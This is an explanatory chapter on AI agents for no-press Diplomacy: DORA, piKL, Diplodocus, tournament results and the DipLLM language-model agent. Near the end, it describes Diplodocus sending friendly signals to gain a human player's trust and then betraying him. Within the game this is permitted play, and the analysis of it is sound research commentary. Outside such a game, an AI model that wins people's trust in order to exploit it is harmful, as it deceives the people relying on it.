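The simplest version of the method, iterated best response (IBR), always responds to the latest network. This risks the cycling seen earlier with the attacker and defender.

The usual remedy is **fictitious play**, in which each player responds to the average of everything the opponents have played so far. In two-player zero-sum games the players' average policies converge to a Nash equilibrium. Anthony and colleagues proved that an idealised, continuous-time version with more players converges to a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is the same weaker guarantee that regret matching has. They built two approximations:

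- **FPPI-1** trains the network to imitate the average of all the best responses so far, and responds to that network. To keep the average right, the program has to go back to old versions of the network and recreate their responses, so it goes on learning from weak early play.
- **FPPI-2** trains the network to imitate only the newest best response. The opponents' orders come from an earlier version of the network, picked at random, with the same version playing all six opponents. The program can use its newest value function throughout.

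All three methods clearly improved on imitation. Paquette and colleagues had not achieved this with ordinary reinforcement learning. When Anthony and colleagues tried a similar method on their own network, the network improved for about three million steps and then got worse. In the table below, a win scores 100%, and survivors share the score equally if a game runs out of time. The figures are therefore not directly comparable with sum-of-squares scores. In the last column, the opponents are drawn from 15 agents that Anthony and colleagues had trained with variants of the method.

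| Method | Alone against six DipNets | One DipNet against six copies | Alone against six trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBR | 20.7% | 1.8% | 16.4% |
| FPPI-1 | 26.4% | 2.3% | 9.3% |
| FPPI-2 | 19.4% | 0.8% | 17.6% |

The feared cycling did not appear in the runs that Anthony and colleagues examined, where nearly every saved version of the network beat all the earlier ones, even under IBR. But the agents remained exploitable. The strongest opponent that the researchers designed against a particular agent scored 48% when it played alone against six copies of that agent.

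FPPI-2 did best among trained agents and worst among DipNets, which imitate people. In all three methods, half of the candidate actions came from the original imitation network. When Anthony and colleagues took every candidate from the latest network instead, FPPI-2 scored almost the same among trained agents (17.4%) but only 13.2% among DipNets, slightly below the 14.3% par. This version had learned to do well among agents like itself without improving among human-like ones.

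The finished agents take their moves directly from the network, without search, so they play quickly. Search could still improve their play a lot. One player that ran a larger sampled best response on top of its trained network, with 256 candidates, scored between 28% and 44% against six trained networks that did not search.

### An equilibrium at every position

Bakhtin and colleagues put an equilibrium search like SearchBot's inside the training loop. They call the method deep Nash value iteration (DNVI) and also use that name for agents that start from networks trained on human games. **DORA** starts from random networks and trains without human games. Its name stands for "Double Oracle Reinforcement learning for Action exploration", after an extra step that looks for new actions.

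In each position of a training game, the program samples 250 actions for every player from a proposal network and keeps up to 50 of the most likely. It then runs 256 iterations of regret matching on these candidates. It applies the value function immediately after the current turn, which replaces SearchBot's rollouts and takes much less computation. The players draw their actions from the resulting policies, but about one time in ten they pick a candidate at random to add variety.

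The program uses the result of the search to update both networks. The proposal network learns to predict the equilibrium policies, so it will suggest better candidates next time. The value of the position s moves toward the average value that the equilibrium predicts for the next turn:

V(s) ← (1 − α) V(s) + α [ r(s) + γ Σ_a σ(a) V(f(s, a)) ].

In this formula, a is a combination of all the players' actions, σ(a) is its probability under the equilibrium policies, and f(s, a) is the position it leads to. r(s) is any score awarded in position s. The discount factor γ can make later scores count for less, and the learning rate α sets the size of the update.

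For example, in the two-centre game at equilibrium, the attacker wins 2 with probability 1/9 and 1 with probability 4/9, for an average of 2/3. If the current estimate is 1, there is no immediate score or discounting, and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.97. Repeated updates bring it down toward 2/3.

Self-play training first uses the final scores to correct the values of positions near the end of the game. Those values then improve the searches a turn earlier, and so on back to the opening. The value of an early position therefore comes to reflect equilibrium play by everybody from there on, whereas SearchBot's rollouts simulate everybody playing like the imitation network.

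Bakhtin and colleagues proved that an exact version of this procedure converges to the values of a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but no such proof exists for seven players. The exact version stores values in a table and considers every legal action.

### Finding orders the network would not propose

The search can choose only among actions that the proposal network generates, and the network learns only from the actions the search chooses. As a result, the search may never try a good action that starts with a very low probability. This problem matters most for DORA, which has no human games from which to learn sensible orders.

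The **double-oracle step** adds new candidates while the search is under way. In training it works like this:

1. Compute an equilibrium among the current candidates.
2. For one player, generate about 1,000 new actions. To make each one, take an action that the player is likely to choose at equilibrium, pick a random place on the map, and give random legal orders to the player's units next to it.
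3. Find the new action that scores best against the other players' equilibrium policies. If it beats the player's current average score by more than 0.04 (four percentage points), add it to the candidates and compute the equilibrium again.
4. Do the same for the other players, and repeat for up to six rounds or until nobody gains.

If a new action ends up in the final equilibrium, the proposal network learns to suggest it. Changing the orders of only neighbouring units makes finding a useful new action much more likely, because units that need to coordinate are usually close together and the rest of the action is already good.

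In a game between the agent, playing France, and a person, only two of Austria's more than four million legal actions could dislodge a French unit. The agent's search considered neither, so it missed the risk in moving an army from Marseilles to Piedmont, which blocked the only retreat from Tyrolia. The human player found the attack, and France lost the army in Tyrolia. After training with the double-oracle step, DORA's proposal network generated the Austrian attack by itself.

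Bakhtin and colleagues compared agents trained with and without the step in a two-player version of the game. The step raised an agent's rating by 96 Elo points, which corresponds to scoring about 63% head-to-head. Adding entirely random actions instead raised it by only 29 points. In the seven-player game, an agent trained from scratch without the step scored 3.5% when playing alone against six SearchBots. After a further 60,000 training updates that included the step, it scored 8.0%. Some of that gain may come from the longer training, because they report no run with 60,000 extra updates that left the step out.

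### The cost of searching in every training game

SearchBot runs one search per turn when it plays, or perhaps 20 in a game. Self-play training also needs a search for each position, and it uses far more positions. DORA's seven-player training took 600,000 updates, each using 1,024 positions. The program limited its training speed so that it would use each position about six times at most, so it needed something like 100 million positions. At the two minutes SearchBot takes for a move in a live game, searching them all would take one GPU almost 400 years.

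Leaving out rollouts made each search much faster, but it still took a lot of computation. With the full 50 candidates for each of seven players, 256 iterations require 89,600 evaluations if none repeat, 400 times as many as sampled best response. The double-oracle step takes even more computation than computing the equilibrium, because the program has to evaluate a thousand new actions for a player before it can add one.

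Bakhtin and colleagues trained their final two-player agent on 192 GPUs for around a week. Four of the GPUs updated the networks, and the other 188 played games. Seven-player games are four to five times as long, and computing each equilibrium takes about three times as many operations. To limit the computation for seven-player training, they used smaller networks and added the double-oracle step only in the later part of training.

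### Two players

In the France vs. Austria variant, two powers play on the full map under the normal rules, and the winner needs 18 centres. The number of possible actions is still enormous, but there are no alliances, and the theory of two-player zero-sum games applies.

Five leading players of this variant on webDiplomacy, including the top-ranked one, played 26 counted games against DORA. They could first practise against it as much as they liked. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, which is the harder side. (Between equally strong agents, France wins only about a third of the time.)

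DORA scored 87% overall, or 78% after a correction for luck. For each turn, the correction compares the value of the action DORA randomly drew with the average value of the actions it might have drawn, given what the opponent did. In the two-centre game, an attacker playing the equilibrium wins 2 if it strikes A while the defender is at B. Its average against that defence is 2/3, so the correction subtracts the other 4/3 as luck.

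DORA reached a superhuman standard in this variant without any human games, but it was still some way from an equilibrium. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another agent solely to beat it, and that agent won 90.5% of its games. When DORA also ran the double-oracle step during play, the attacker's win rate fell to 85.8%. Unlike a human opponent, the attacker could run DORA's search and see the probabilities of DORA's moves.

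### Seven players

The same method gave a very different result in the full no-press game. The table shows sum-of-squares scores for one copy of the agent on the left against six copies of the agent at the top. DNVI-NPU is a version of DNVI whose training games take all their candidate actions from the original human-imitation network. ("NPU" stands for "no proposal update".)

| One copy of | vs six DipNets | vs six SearchBots | vs six DORAs | vs six DNVI-NPUs |
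|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| DNVI-NPU | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

A lone DORA scored 11.0% against six SearchBots, and a lone SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six DORAs. Both scores are below the one-seventh (about 14.3%) that equal players would average, so DORA's low score doesn't mean it is simply the weaker player. DNVI-NPU beats SearchBot easily, but it also does very badly alone among DORAs, as DORA does among copies of DNVI-NPU.

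Bakhtin and colleagues take this as evidence that Diplomacy has several incompatible equilibria and that self-play from scratch settles on one that people do not use. An outsider playing with six DORAs does not share their habits about who attacks and who supports, and its neighbours can easily combine against it.

The clearest evidence comes from two runs of DORA that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. A lone agent from one run scored 7.5% against six from the other, and 3.2% when the roles were reversed. A difference in skill could explain one low score but not both. Incompatible conventions may not be the whole explanation, however. Each DORA learned to evaluate positions only from games among copies of itself, so it may also misjudge unfamiliar positions that arise when others play differently.

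Self-play from scratch gained little against human-like opponents. DORA scored 22.8% among DipNets, no better than the 23.4% scored by an imitation network of the same new design that used no search.

Starting from human games helped, but further self-play gradually undid the benefit. DNVI-NPU scored 36.3% against six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates, 34.3% after 100,000 and 28.4% after 300,000. When the proposal network was also updated during self-play, the score had already fallen to 20.5% after 100,000 updates. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore got their best agent by holding the proposals fixed and stopping early. Its advantage over SearchBot came from training rather than from the newer network design, since SearchBot with that design scored only 13.9% against six copies of the original.

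In 2022, a larger team retrained DORA for a tournament in which one agent played against six people per game. Bakhtin and colleagues report that it averaged a score of 13% over 50 games and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. That score is close to average for a field that ranged from beginners to experts, but far below DORA's results in the two-player game, which it dominated.

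Three expert players reviewed DORA's games without knowing which agent had played them. One thought it misjudged what people were likely to do. As Turkey, it repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack, and as France, it attacked Italy when Italy was its only ally. Another expert wrote that it had "a habit of annoying many players", because it attacked several at once without accounting for how they would respond.

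### What replaced these methods

All of these agents are now mainly of historical interest. In 2022 Bakhtin and colleagues compared them in a pool of agents built on human play, filling every seat in each game at random. FPPI-2 averaged 9%, DORA 13%, DNVI 15% and DNVI-NPU 20%. Two versions of the team's new agent, Diplodocus, averaged 28% and 29%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FPPI-2, which used its published 2020 network while the others had a newer design, and the choice of pool put DORA at a disadvantage. In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested DNVI and DORA in a different pool, without search during play, and they averaged 6.6% and 5.7%.

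Diplodocus keeps DORA's training loop, including the search at every position, but starts from networks trained on human games and penalises the search for moving away from human play. It also omits the double-oracle step, which Bakhtin and colleagues found unnecessary once the model of human play supplied enough variety.

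## Keeping the search close to human play

The penalty in Diplodocus comes from piKL, an algorithm that Jacob, Wu and colleagues designed in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) for agents that should play well and still resemble people. Imitation networks resemble people but play worse than the strong players they learn from. Self-play makes an agent stronger, but it also makes the agent less like a person and so worse at predicting what people will do. In the paper's comparison on no-press games, DORA's most likely orders matched only 29.1% of the orders people gave, and DNVI-NPU's matched 37.8%.

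They first showed in chess and Go that a search that stays near the imitation network can play better than the network alone and also predict human moves better. In chess, they added a short search to a network trained on players rated about 1900. With the search, the network predicted such players' moves 54.3% of the time, compared with 53.2% without it, and won 88% of its games against the network alone. The gain in prediction was larger for stronger players and in slower games, which suggests that search helps because people plan ahead too.

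### The penalty

The model of human play that the search has to stay close to is the **anchor policy**, written τ. In Diplomacy it is an imitation network. The **KL divergence** measures how far a policy π is from it:

D(π ‖ τ) = Σ_a π(a) ln(π(a) / τ(a)).

This is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows as π puts more probability on actions that people rarely choose. In piKL, each player i tries to maximise

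uᵢ(π) − λ D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ),

where uᵢ is the player's expected score and λ sets the price of departing from the anchor. Developers use the same kind of penalty when they train language models on human feedback, as *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) notes, to keep a model from drifting away from a trusted reference.

Suppose that in the two-centre game, human attackers strike centre A, the more valuable one, 80% of the time, and the defender covers A 90% of the time. Striking A then earns an average of 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, while striking B earns an average of 0.9. The table compares three policies for the attacker.

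| Attacker's policy | Average winnings | KL divergence from anchor | Winnings minus penalty, λ = 0.5 | Winnings minus penalty, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike A 80% of the time (the anchor) | 0.34 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Strike A half the time | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Always strike B | 0.90 | 1.61 | 0.10 | 0.74 |

Always striking B wins the most, but with λ = 0.5 the penalty cancels nearly all of the gain. An even mixture then does best of the three. With λ = 0.1 the attacker should strike B almost every time.

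### The update rule

To find the best policy for every player at once, piKL adapts **hedge**, a procedure similar to regret matching. Let Q(a) be what action a would have earned on average against the actions drawn for the other players up to now. On each iteration, piKL sets

π(a) ∝ exp{ [Q(a) + λ ln τ(a)] / (κ + λ) }.

The symbol ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add up to 1. The term κ makes the early iterations cautious and shrinks toward zero, so in the limit

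π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ).

The search multiplies the probability that a human would choose each action by a factor that increases with the action's average score. If one action's average score is λ higher than another's, its odds against the other are multiplied by e, or about 2.7.

With λ = 0.5, the attacker's weights are 0.8 × e^0.4 = 1.19 for A and 0.2 × e^1.8 = 1.21 for B, so it strikes A 49.7% of the time. With λ = 0.1, the weights are 5.9 for A and 1,621 for B, so it strikes A only 0.4% of the time.

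SearchBot's opening move as Turkey illustrates the penalty's effect. The search preferred Armenia to Constantinople because Armenia's estimated score was one percentage point higher, although the imitation network gave Armenia a probability of 25% and Constantinople 62%. If these were the only two options and the estimates stayed fixed, the same formula implies that piKL would choose Armenia 31% of the time with λ = 0.1, 52% with λ = 0.01, and almost always with λ = 0.001. Choosing λ therefore means deciding how small a difference in estimated score should override human habit.

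### Choosing among equilibria

Now suppose the defender plays the equilibrium policy and covers A two thirds of the time. Both targets then earn the attacker 2/3 on average, so they get the same exponential factor and the formula returns the anchor, 80% A and 20% B. Every policy earns the same against this defender, so only the penalty affects the choice, and the attacker loses nothing by choosing targets as people do.

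The defender would soon adjust to an attacker who strikes A so often. If both sides run piKL with λ = 0.1, and the defender's anchor covers each centre half the time, the attacker ends up striking A 36.7% of the time and the defender covering it 73.1% of the time. At the ordinary equilibrium the figures are 33.3% and 66.7%, so the anchor changes play only slightly.

The effect can be much larger when players have to coordinate. In the attack on Rumania, the power that moves in gets 2, its supporter gets 1, and both get nothing if their orders don't match. Suppose that in human games Turkey moves 80% of the time and Austria supports 80% of the time. With λ = 0.5, the penalised game has only one equilibrium, in which Turkey moves 99.4% of the time and Austria supports 96.6% of the time. The reverse arrangement, with Austria moving and Turkey supporting, is no longer stable because each side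 does better by shifting toward the human convention. Two agents with the same anchor would therefore almost always give matching orders, even if they had never met.

With λ = 0.1, both arrangements are stable again, so a weak penalty cannot guarantee that the search finds the human convention. In Diplomacy, though, the candidate actions and the value function can also push the search toward that convention if they come from human games.

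### What piKL converges to

Jacob and colleagues proved that in two-player zero-sum games, the players' average policies converge to a Nash equilibrium of the penalised game. At that equilibrium, neither player can gain more than λ ln(1/τ_min) in the original game by switching policies, where τ_min is the lowest probability that the player's anchor gives to any action. In the two-centre example, this limit is 0.16 for the attacker, who could actually gain about 0.07. Bakhtin and colleagues later proved that the players' latest policies converge too. Regret matching has no such guarantee, so SearchBot's use of its final policy needed a separate justification.

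The theoretical guarantees are weaker with seven players. Each player ends up with no regret in the penalised game, and the average policy's KL divergence from the anchor is at most D/λ in the limit, where D is an upper bound on the rewards. Diplomacy scores run from 0 to 1, so with λ = 0.001 the bound is 1,000. A policy that always picks an action humans choose one time in a million has a divergence of only 13.8, so the bound rules out almost nothing. Only experiments can show whether the agent stays human-like at a value of λ that lets it play well.

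### Results in Diplomacy

Jacob and colleagues used the imitation network to list up to 30 actions per player, then ran 512 search iterations on those actions. The table shows sum-of-squares scores against the imitation network. An agent as strong as the network would score 14.3%. The standard error is at most 1.7 points.

| Penalty | One piKL agent against six imitators | One imitator against six piKL agents |
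|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | 21.1% | 8.3% |
| λ = 0.01 | 44.2% | 2.5% |
| λ = 0.001 | 52.7% | 1.8% |
| λ = 0.0001 | 49.7% | 2.1% |
| λ = 0.00001 | 46.9% | 1.6% |
| None (hedge) | 46.5% | 1.5% |

With λ = 0.1, piKL played clearly better than the imitation network and predicted human orders in 226 games about as accurately. Unlike in chess and Go, it did not predict people more accurately than imitation. With λ = 0.001, it played better and predicted human orders more accurately than search without a penalty. The gain in strength is somewhat surprising because a penalty normally lowers an agent's score, but here the penalty applies to all seven players in the search, so it also gives the agent more realistic opponents to plan against.

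The advantage was smaller in a mixed pool. When Jacob and colleagues drew all seven players at random from eight agents, piKL with λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9% and the same system with unpenalised regret matching averaged 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. Most of piKL's lead over older agents such as SearchBot, which averaged 13.4%, came from better networks. These included a value function trained to predict the results of short rollouts, so the search no longer had to run them.

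### Opponents of unknown skill

A single λ models all players as equally careful, but in real games one neighbour may be an expert and another a beginner. For Diplodocus, Bakhtin and colleagues therefore replaced the single λ with a range of values, a method they call **DiL-piKL** ("distributional lambda piKL"). On each iteration, the search draws a λ for each player from 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, all equally likely. A player with a high λ behaves much like the imitation network, mistakes included, while one with a low λ nearly always chooses the best action available.

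Suppose the attacker in the two-centre game is equally likely to have λ = 0.5 or λ = 0.1 and responds to a defender who covers A 90% of the time. The defender should then expect an attack on A about 25% of the time, the average of 49.7% and 0.4%. The search makes such predictions for every player in Diplomacy.

Diplodocus itself then plays as the strongest type, with λ = 0.0001. In the search, the other players respond to the whole range of types, because real opponents don't know which type they are facing. (On the first turn all the values are higher and it plays with λ = 0.01, which gives it more varied and more human openings.)

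Separating the two uses of λ lets the agent predict people without copying their mistakes. At the extreme, the agent has no penalty and everybody else has an unlimited one, so the agent plays a best response to the imitation network. Bakhtin and colleagues built this version and called it BRBot. Its weakness is that it learns to rely on blunders that human opponents don't make, because the imitation network blunders more than people do.

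### Training Diplodocus

Diplodocus learns by the same loop as DORA, with a few differences that keep human play in it:

- Both networks start as imitation networks, trained on about 46,000 games from webDiplomacy. The original imitation network also stays on as the anchor and never changes during training.
- The search is DiL-piKL instead of regret matching.
- The program picks a λ at random when it chooses a move to play and when it sets the target for the proposal network. The network therefore goes on suggesting ordinary human moves as well as optimised ones, and the value function sees positions that arise from both.

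The value function matters most in positions that need exact play, such as a defensive line that holds only if the defenders make no mistakes. An imitation network blunders in these positions, so a value function based on its games underrates the defence.

Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions that differ only in the λ values used in training. Diplodocus-Low used 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High used 0.01 and 0.1. During training, Diplodocus-High grew much stronger against human-like agents while still predicting human moves well, whereas DORA and DNVI did far worse on both measures. Using DiL-piKL during play produced large gains only with networks that had also trained with it. With networks trained by imitation alone, it scored about the same as plain hedge.

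In the pool of agents mentioned in the previous section, Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%, well ahead of BRBot's 18%. But five of the eight baseline agents in that pool used DiL-piKL, so the pool favoured Diplodocus, which is built on the same method.

### The tournament

Games against people gave a more independent test. In early 2022, Meta (formerly Facebook) ran the no-press tournament in which DORA did poorly. It had 200 games and 62 human players, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, all anonymous, and the people knew that one player was an agent but not which one. The organisers paid them by the hour rather than by result, so that nobody had a reason to collude. Turns lasted five minutes. From the game year 1909 onward, games could end at random, with odds that the players knew and the agents had trained on. Diplodocus-High, Diplodocus-Low, BRBot and DORA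 played 50 games each.

The table shows the top-ranked of the 43 participants with at least five games, along with DORA's rank. The rating accounts for the strength of the opponents and the powers each participant drew.

| Rank | Participant | Rating | Average score (± standard error) | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diplodocus-High | 181 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| 2 | Human | 162 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
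| 3 | Diplodocus-Low | 152 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| 4 | Human | 138 | 22% ± 9% | 7 |
| 5 | Human | 136 | 22% ± 3% | 57 |
| 6 | BRBot | 119 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| 32 | DORA | −20 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

Both versions of Diplodocus scored about twice the human average of roughly 13%. Their lead over the best people is well within the margin of error, and Bakhtin and colleagues claim only that Diplodocus plays at least as well as the experts in the tournament. The results also don't clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot. In many of the first 80 or so games, the contractor ended play earlier than the rules allowed.

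Three experts then reviewed seven games by each agent without knowing which agent was which. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like as an ally, but they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low's play "exceptional" and another called it "very weak". Each expert saw different games, which may explain part of the disagreement.

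Their criticisms of its alliances are more informative. One wrote that Diplodocus-Low seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, and so abandoned promising cooperation before that could bring any benefit. Another found that Diplodocus-High kept proposing the same alliance to players who had refused it, sometimes while they were attacking Diplodocus. Predicting typical human moves evidently did not make Diplodocus good at judging how a particular neighbour felt about it.

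### What it was like to play against

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who later helped to develop Cicero, played against Meta's agent in these games. He called one game "ridiculous", partly because of how the bot played, according to Hood's *Zijlstra in Ridiculous Dip Game*. His fuller account appears in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of examples of surprising behaviour by AI systems.

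When Diplodocus played Germany, which normally relies on armies, it built mainly fleets early on and went for Scandinavia. This left its border with France weak, and fleets could do little to defend it. Zijlstra recalled that most French players had a chance to attack but didn't, because a Germany full of fleets did not look like a threat. In another game, Diplodocus played England and abandoned its entire homeland, the only place where it could build new units. It later fought its way back and finished in a very strong position.

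Dharna and colleagues find it surprising that an agent trained on so much human play would take such risks. It helps to explain this that Diplodocus chooses its own moves with λ = 0.0001. At that setting, a move with a human probability of one in a million needs an advantage of only about 0.14 percentage points of score to become as likely as a move people always make. With λ = 0.1, no advantage could be large enough. Human play therefore barely restrains the agent's own moves, although it strongly shapes the moves the agent expects from others. Dharna and colleagues add that Diplodocus maximises its average score, whereas experienced players often accept a lower average to avoid disasters.

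In a third game, Diplodocus played Italy and Zijlstra played Austria. Early on, Diplodocus moved into one of Austria's home centres, which players usually take as an act of war. It then built two fleets, which did not threaten Austria's armies, and repeatedly supported Zijlstra's units where they needed no help. Zijlstra took this as an offer of alliance and began to cooperate, leaving himself slightly exposed. Diplodocus "immediately launched a crippling attack".

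A person who played like this would probably have planned the betrayal, but Diplodocus may not have. Its search plans only the current turn, so the supports and the attack could each have been the best-scoring move at the time. But its value function learned from whole games and takes the previous turn's orders into account, so it could have learned that friendly signals lead to good positions, including ones where a neighbour has stopped guarding against an attack. We can't tell from one player's recollection which explanation is right, but it shows that an agent can win trust and exploit it without sending messages.

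Zijlstra has since changed his no-press play. When attacked, he now heads for areas that are easy to hold, such as Scandinavia and Iberia, rather than insisting on defending his home centres. He still avoids the full German opening because it commits him so completely to one alliance, although he suspects it would raise his average score.

### What the penalty does not remove

Diplodocus still depends on a large record of human games. People had already played tens of thousands of Diplomacy games online, but a new game, or even a new map, would have no such record. The anchor also reflects how one website's players played at one time, so it will become less accurate if others change their play as Zijlstra did.

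Agents for purely competitive games can avoid this dependence. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) describes methods, for games such as Stratego, that use a similar penalty only to help training converge. They gradually weaken the penalty or let the reference policy follow the agent's own, so that the penalty no longer influences the final policy. Removing that influence would defeat the penalty's purpose in Diplomacy, which is to hold the agent to conventions that people share.

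The penalty does not reduce the computation the search needs either. The search still has to run in every position of every training game, and each run takes as many evaluations as DORA's, although Diplodocus skips the double-oracle step. According to Xu and colleagues, generating training games for Cicero, which uses another variant of piKL, took up to 448 GPUs.

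## Training a language model on the results of search

DipLLM, which Xu and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, uses far fewer searches than the self-play agents. A piKL search scores the possible actions in a fixed set of games, and a language model learns to choose the actions that scored well. During play, the language model chooses DipLLM's orders without any search.

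The language model is Llama 3 8B, an openly available model with eight billion parameters. It had already been trained on a huge amount of general text, which Xu and colleagues hoped would reduce the number of Diplomacy games it needed. They report that DipLLM beats Cicero, the agent that Meta built in 2022 to negotiate in English, with 1.5% of Cicero's training data. However, all their games were no-press (without negotiation), Cicero played most of them without its search, and the 1.5% is a rough estimate.

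### One order at a time

On each turn, a program gives DipLLM a text description of the board, listing every unit and supply centre and every player's orders from the previous turn. Like DipNet, DipLLM receives only one turn of history. The program then prompts the model for one order at a time. Each prompt includes the orders already chosen this turn and a list of options for the next unit.

In Xu and colleagues' sample prompt, the model is playing Turkey, and an Austrian army is in Greece. The model has already ordered an army in Bulgaria and a fleet in the Aegean Sea to support a move to Greece by the fleet in the Ionian Sea. It now has to choose the Ionian fleet's order. Any order except the move to Greece would waste the two supports.

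This is autoregressive factorization, which DipNet already used in 2019. It suits a language model, which writes by predicting each piece of text from what came before. The training target is new. Search scores complete actions, and Xu and colleagues worked out what those scores imply for each order in the sequence.

### From complete actions to single orders

Write a = (o₁, …, o_D) for a complete action by a player with D units. Let Q(s, a) be its average score in the search from position s, and τ(a | s) the probability that the anchor policy gives it. Xu and colleagues give each action a weight,

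w(a) = exp{ Q(s, a) + β ln τ(a | s) },

where β sets how much the anchor counts. The target policy π* chooses each complete action in proportion to its weight.

The value of an order for unit d is the logarithm of the total weight of all the complete actions that start with the orders chosen so far:

Q_d(s, o₁, …, o_d) = ln Σ w(o₁, …, o_d, o_{d+1}, …, o_D).

The sum runs over every combination of orders for the remaining units. For the last unit there is nothing left to sum over, so the value is just ln w(a). The model should then choose each order with probability

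π_d*(o_d | s, o₁, …, o_{d−1}) = exp Q_d(s, o₁, …, o_d) / Σ_o exp Q_d(s, o₁, …, o_{d−1}, o).

Suppose a player has two armies. The first can hold or attack, and the second can hold or support the attack. The table gives a weight for each combination and compares choosing the orders in sequence with choosing them independently.

| First army | Second army | Weight | Chosen in sequence | Chosen independently |
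|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Support | 6 | 60% | 49% |
| Attack | Hold | 1 | 10% | 21% |
| Hold | Support | 1 | 10% | 21% |
| Hold | Hold | 2 | 20% | 9% |

The combinations that start with an attack have a total weight of 7 out of 10, so the first army attacks with probability 7/10. If it attacks, the second army supports it with probability 6/7. The chance of a supported attack is 7/10 × 6/7 = 0.6, the same as under the joint policy.

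If the model chose each army's order independently, the first would still attack 70% of the time, and the second would support 70% of the time. They would make a supported attack only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. Their orders would fail to match in 42% of cases, compared with 20% when the model chooses the orders in sequence.

Xu and colleagues' first theorem is that choosing in sequence always reproduces the joint policy:

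π₁*(o₁ | s) × π₂*(o₂ | s, o₁) × … × π_D*(o_D | s, o₁, …, o_{D−1}) = π*(a | s).

The proof works because each step's denominator cancels with the previous step's numerator. Both are the total weight of all the actions that start with the earlier orders. In the example, the two 7s cancel, which leaves 6/10.

### The guarantee for two players

The second theorem carries piKL's guarantee over to the new form. In a two-player zero-sum game, suppose both players repeatedly update their policies by this rule. As the number of iterations grows, their average policies approach a pair from which neither player can gain more than

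max_i βᵢδᵢ, where δᵢ = max_a ln(1/τᵢ(a)).

This is the same limit as for piKL itself, which is unsurprising because the first theorem makes the two policies identical.

The limit is loose at the setting Xu and colleagues used, β = 0.1. If the anchor gives some action a probability of one in a million, δ is 13.8 and the limit is 1.38. Scores run only from 0 to 1, so a limit of 1.38 rules out nothing. The theorem also applies only to the exact policies, not to a language model trained to approximate them.

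Diplomacy has seven players, so the theorem doesn't cover it in any case. Xu and colleagues argue that insights from two-player games often carry over, citing the work on DORA and Diplodocus. Similar methods have often worked in practice with more than two players, but Bakhtin and colleagues had no such proof for the seven-player DORA, and two DORAs trained in the same way did badly in games against each other.

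### Labelling the games

DipNet plays the games for the training data, and piKL searches the positions in them, with DipNet as the anchor. The search runs for 256 iterations and considers up to 50 candidate actions per player, as in DORA's training. It estimates scores with a value function previously trained by reinforcement learning.

Xu and colleagues' formula for the weights differs slightly from piKL's, which in its final form divides the whole exponent by the penalty weight. Their formula leaves out this division. With a penalty weight of 0.1, an advantage of ten percentage points in score multiplies an action's odds by about 2.7 in piKL but by only 1.1 in their formula. Taken literally, their formula would make the target policy nearly uniform. In their example of an opening turn, however, the search policy puts most of its probability on two actions, so their program probably does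 make the division or uses scores on a larger scale.

Computing Q_d exactly would also take too long, because the sum covers every way of completing the action. Xu and colleagues replace the sum with one term, the weight of the complete action that the program recorded. Every order in an action therefore gets the same value. In the two-army example, an attack gets ln 6 when the other army supports it and ln 1, or zero, when the other army holds. Its exact value is ln 7 in both cases.

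The program turns each recorded action into one training example per unit. It then adjusts the language model's policy π_φ to maximise the average of

exp(Q_d) × ln π_φ(o_d | s, o₁, …, o_{d−1}).

The first factor gives more weight to orders from high-scoring actions. Without it, this would be ordinary fine-tuning, which raises the probability of whatever the training data contain. Training makes five passes through the data and uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original network fixed and trains a small number of added parameters.

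The shared values would do no harm if the data contained each candidate action once. The two examples with an attack would have a total weight of 7 and the two without it a total of 3, as in the exact calculation. But Xu and colleagues say that they draw the actions from the search policy, so good actions already appear more often. Weighting them as well counts their quality twice. In the example, the model would learn to make a supported attack 86% of the time, when the target is 60%. (In a proof, they instead describe the recorded action as the one with the highest weight. A model trained only on those would make a supported attack every time.)

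The loss also lacks a normalising term. Xu and colleagues start by minimising the KL divergence between π_d* and π_φ, where the weights of a unit's options always add up to 1, but their final formula omits the division that ensures this. The omission would not change the learned policy if the model could match the target perfectly everywhere. A real model can't, so training with this loss gives priority to positions where the player already expects a high score.

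How much this matters depends on the scale of the scores. If they run from 0 to 1 and the program uses the formula as printed, a winning position counts at most about 2.7 times as much as a hopeless one with the same anchor probabilities. If the program divides the scores by 0.1, the ratio can reach 22,000. The model would then learn almost nothing about defending bad positions, unless the program corrects for this another way.

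The method worked better than two common alternatives. A model trained with it scored 29.3% when playing alone against six DipNets. A model trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning, scored 23.4%. One trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers, scored 1.2%. Xu and colleagues think DPO failed because it is often unclear which of two complete actions is better, especially when the benefit comes many turns later.

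### Results against other agents

In their main test, Xu and colleagues pair agents at random from a pool of five. One copy of the first agent plays against six copies of the second, and no agent uses search during play.

| Agent | Sum-of-squares score | Outright wins | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DipLLM | 23.0% | 22.3% | 27.4% |
| Cicero | 20.8% | 20.5% | 29.4% |
| DNVI | 6.6% | 4.3% | 59.9% |
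| DORA | 5.7% | 4.7% | 62.3% |
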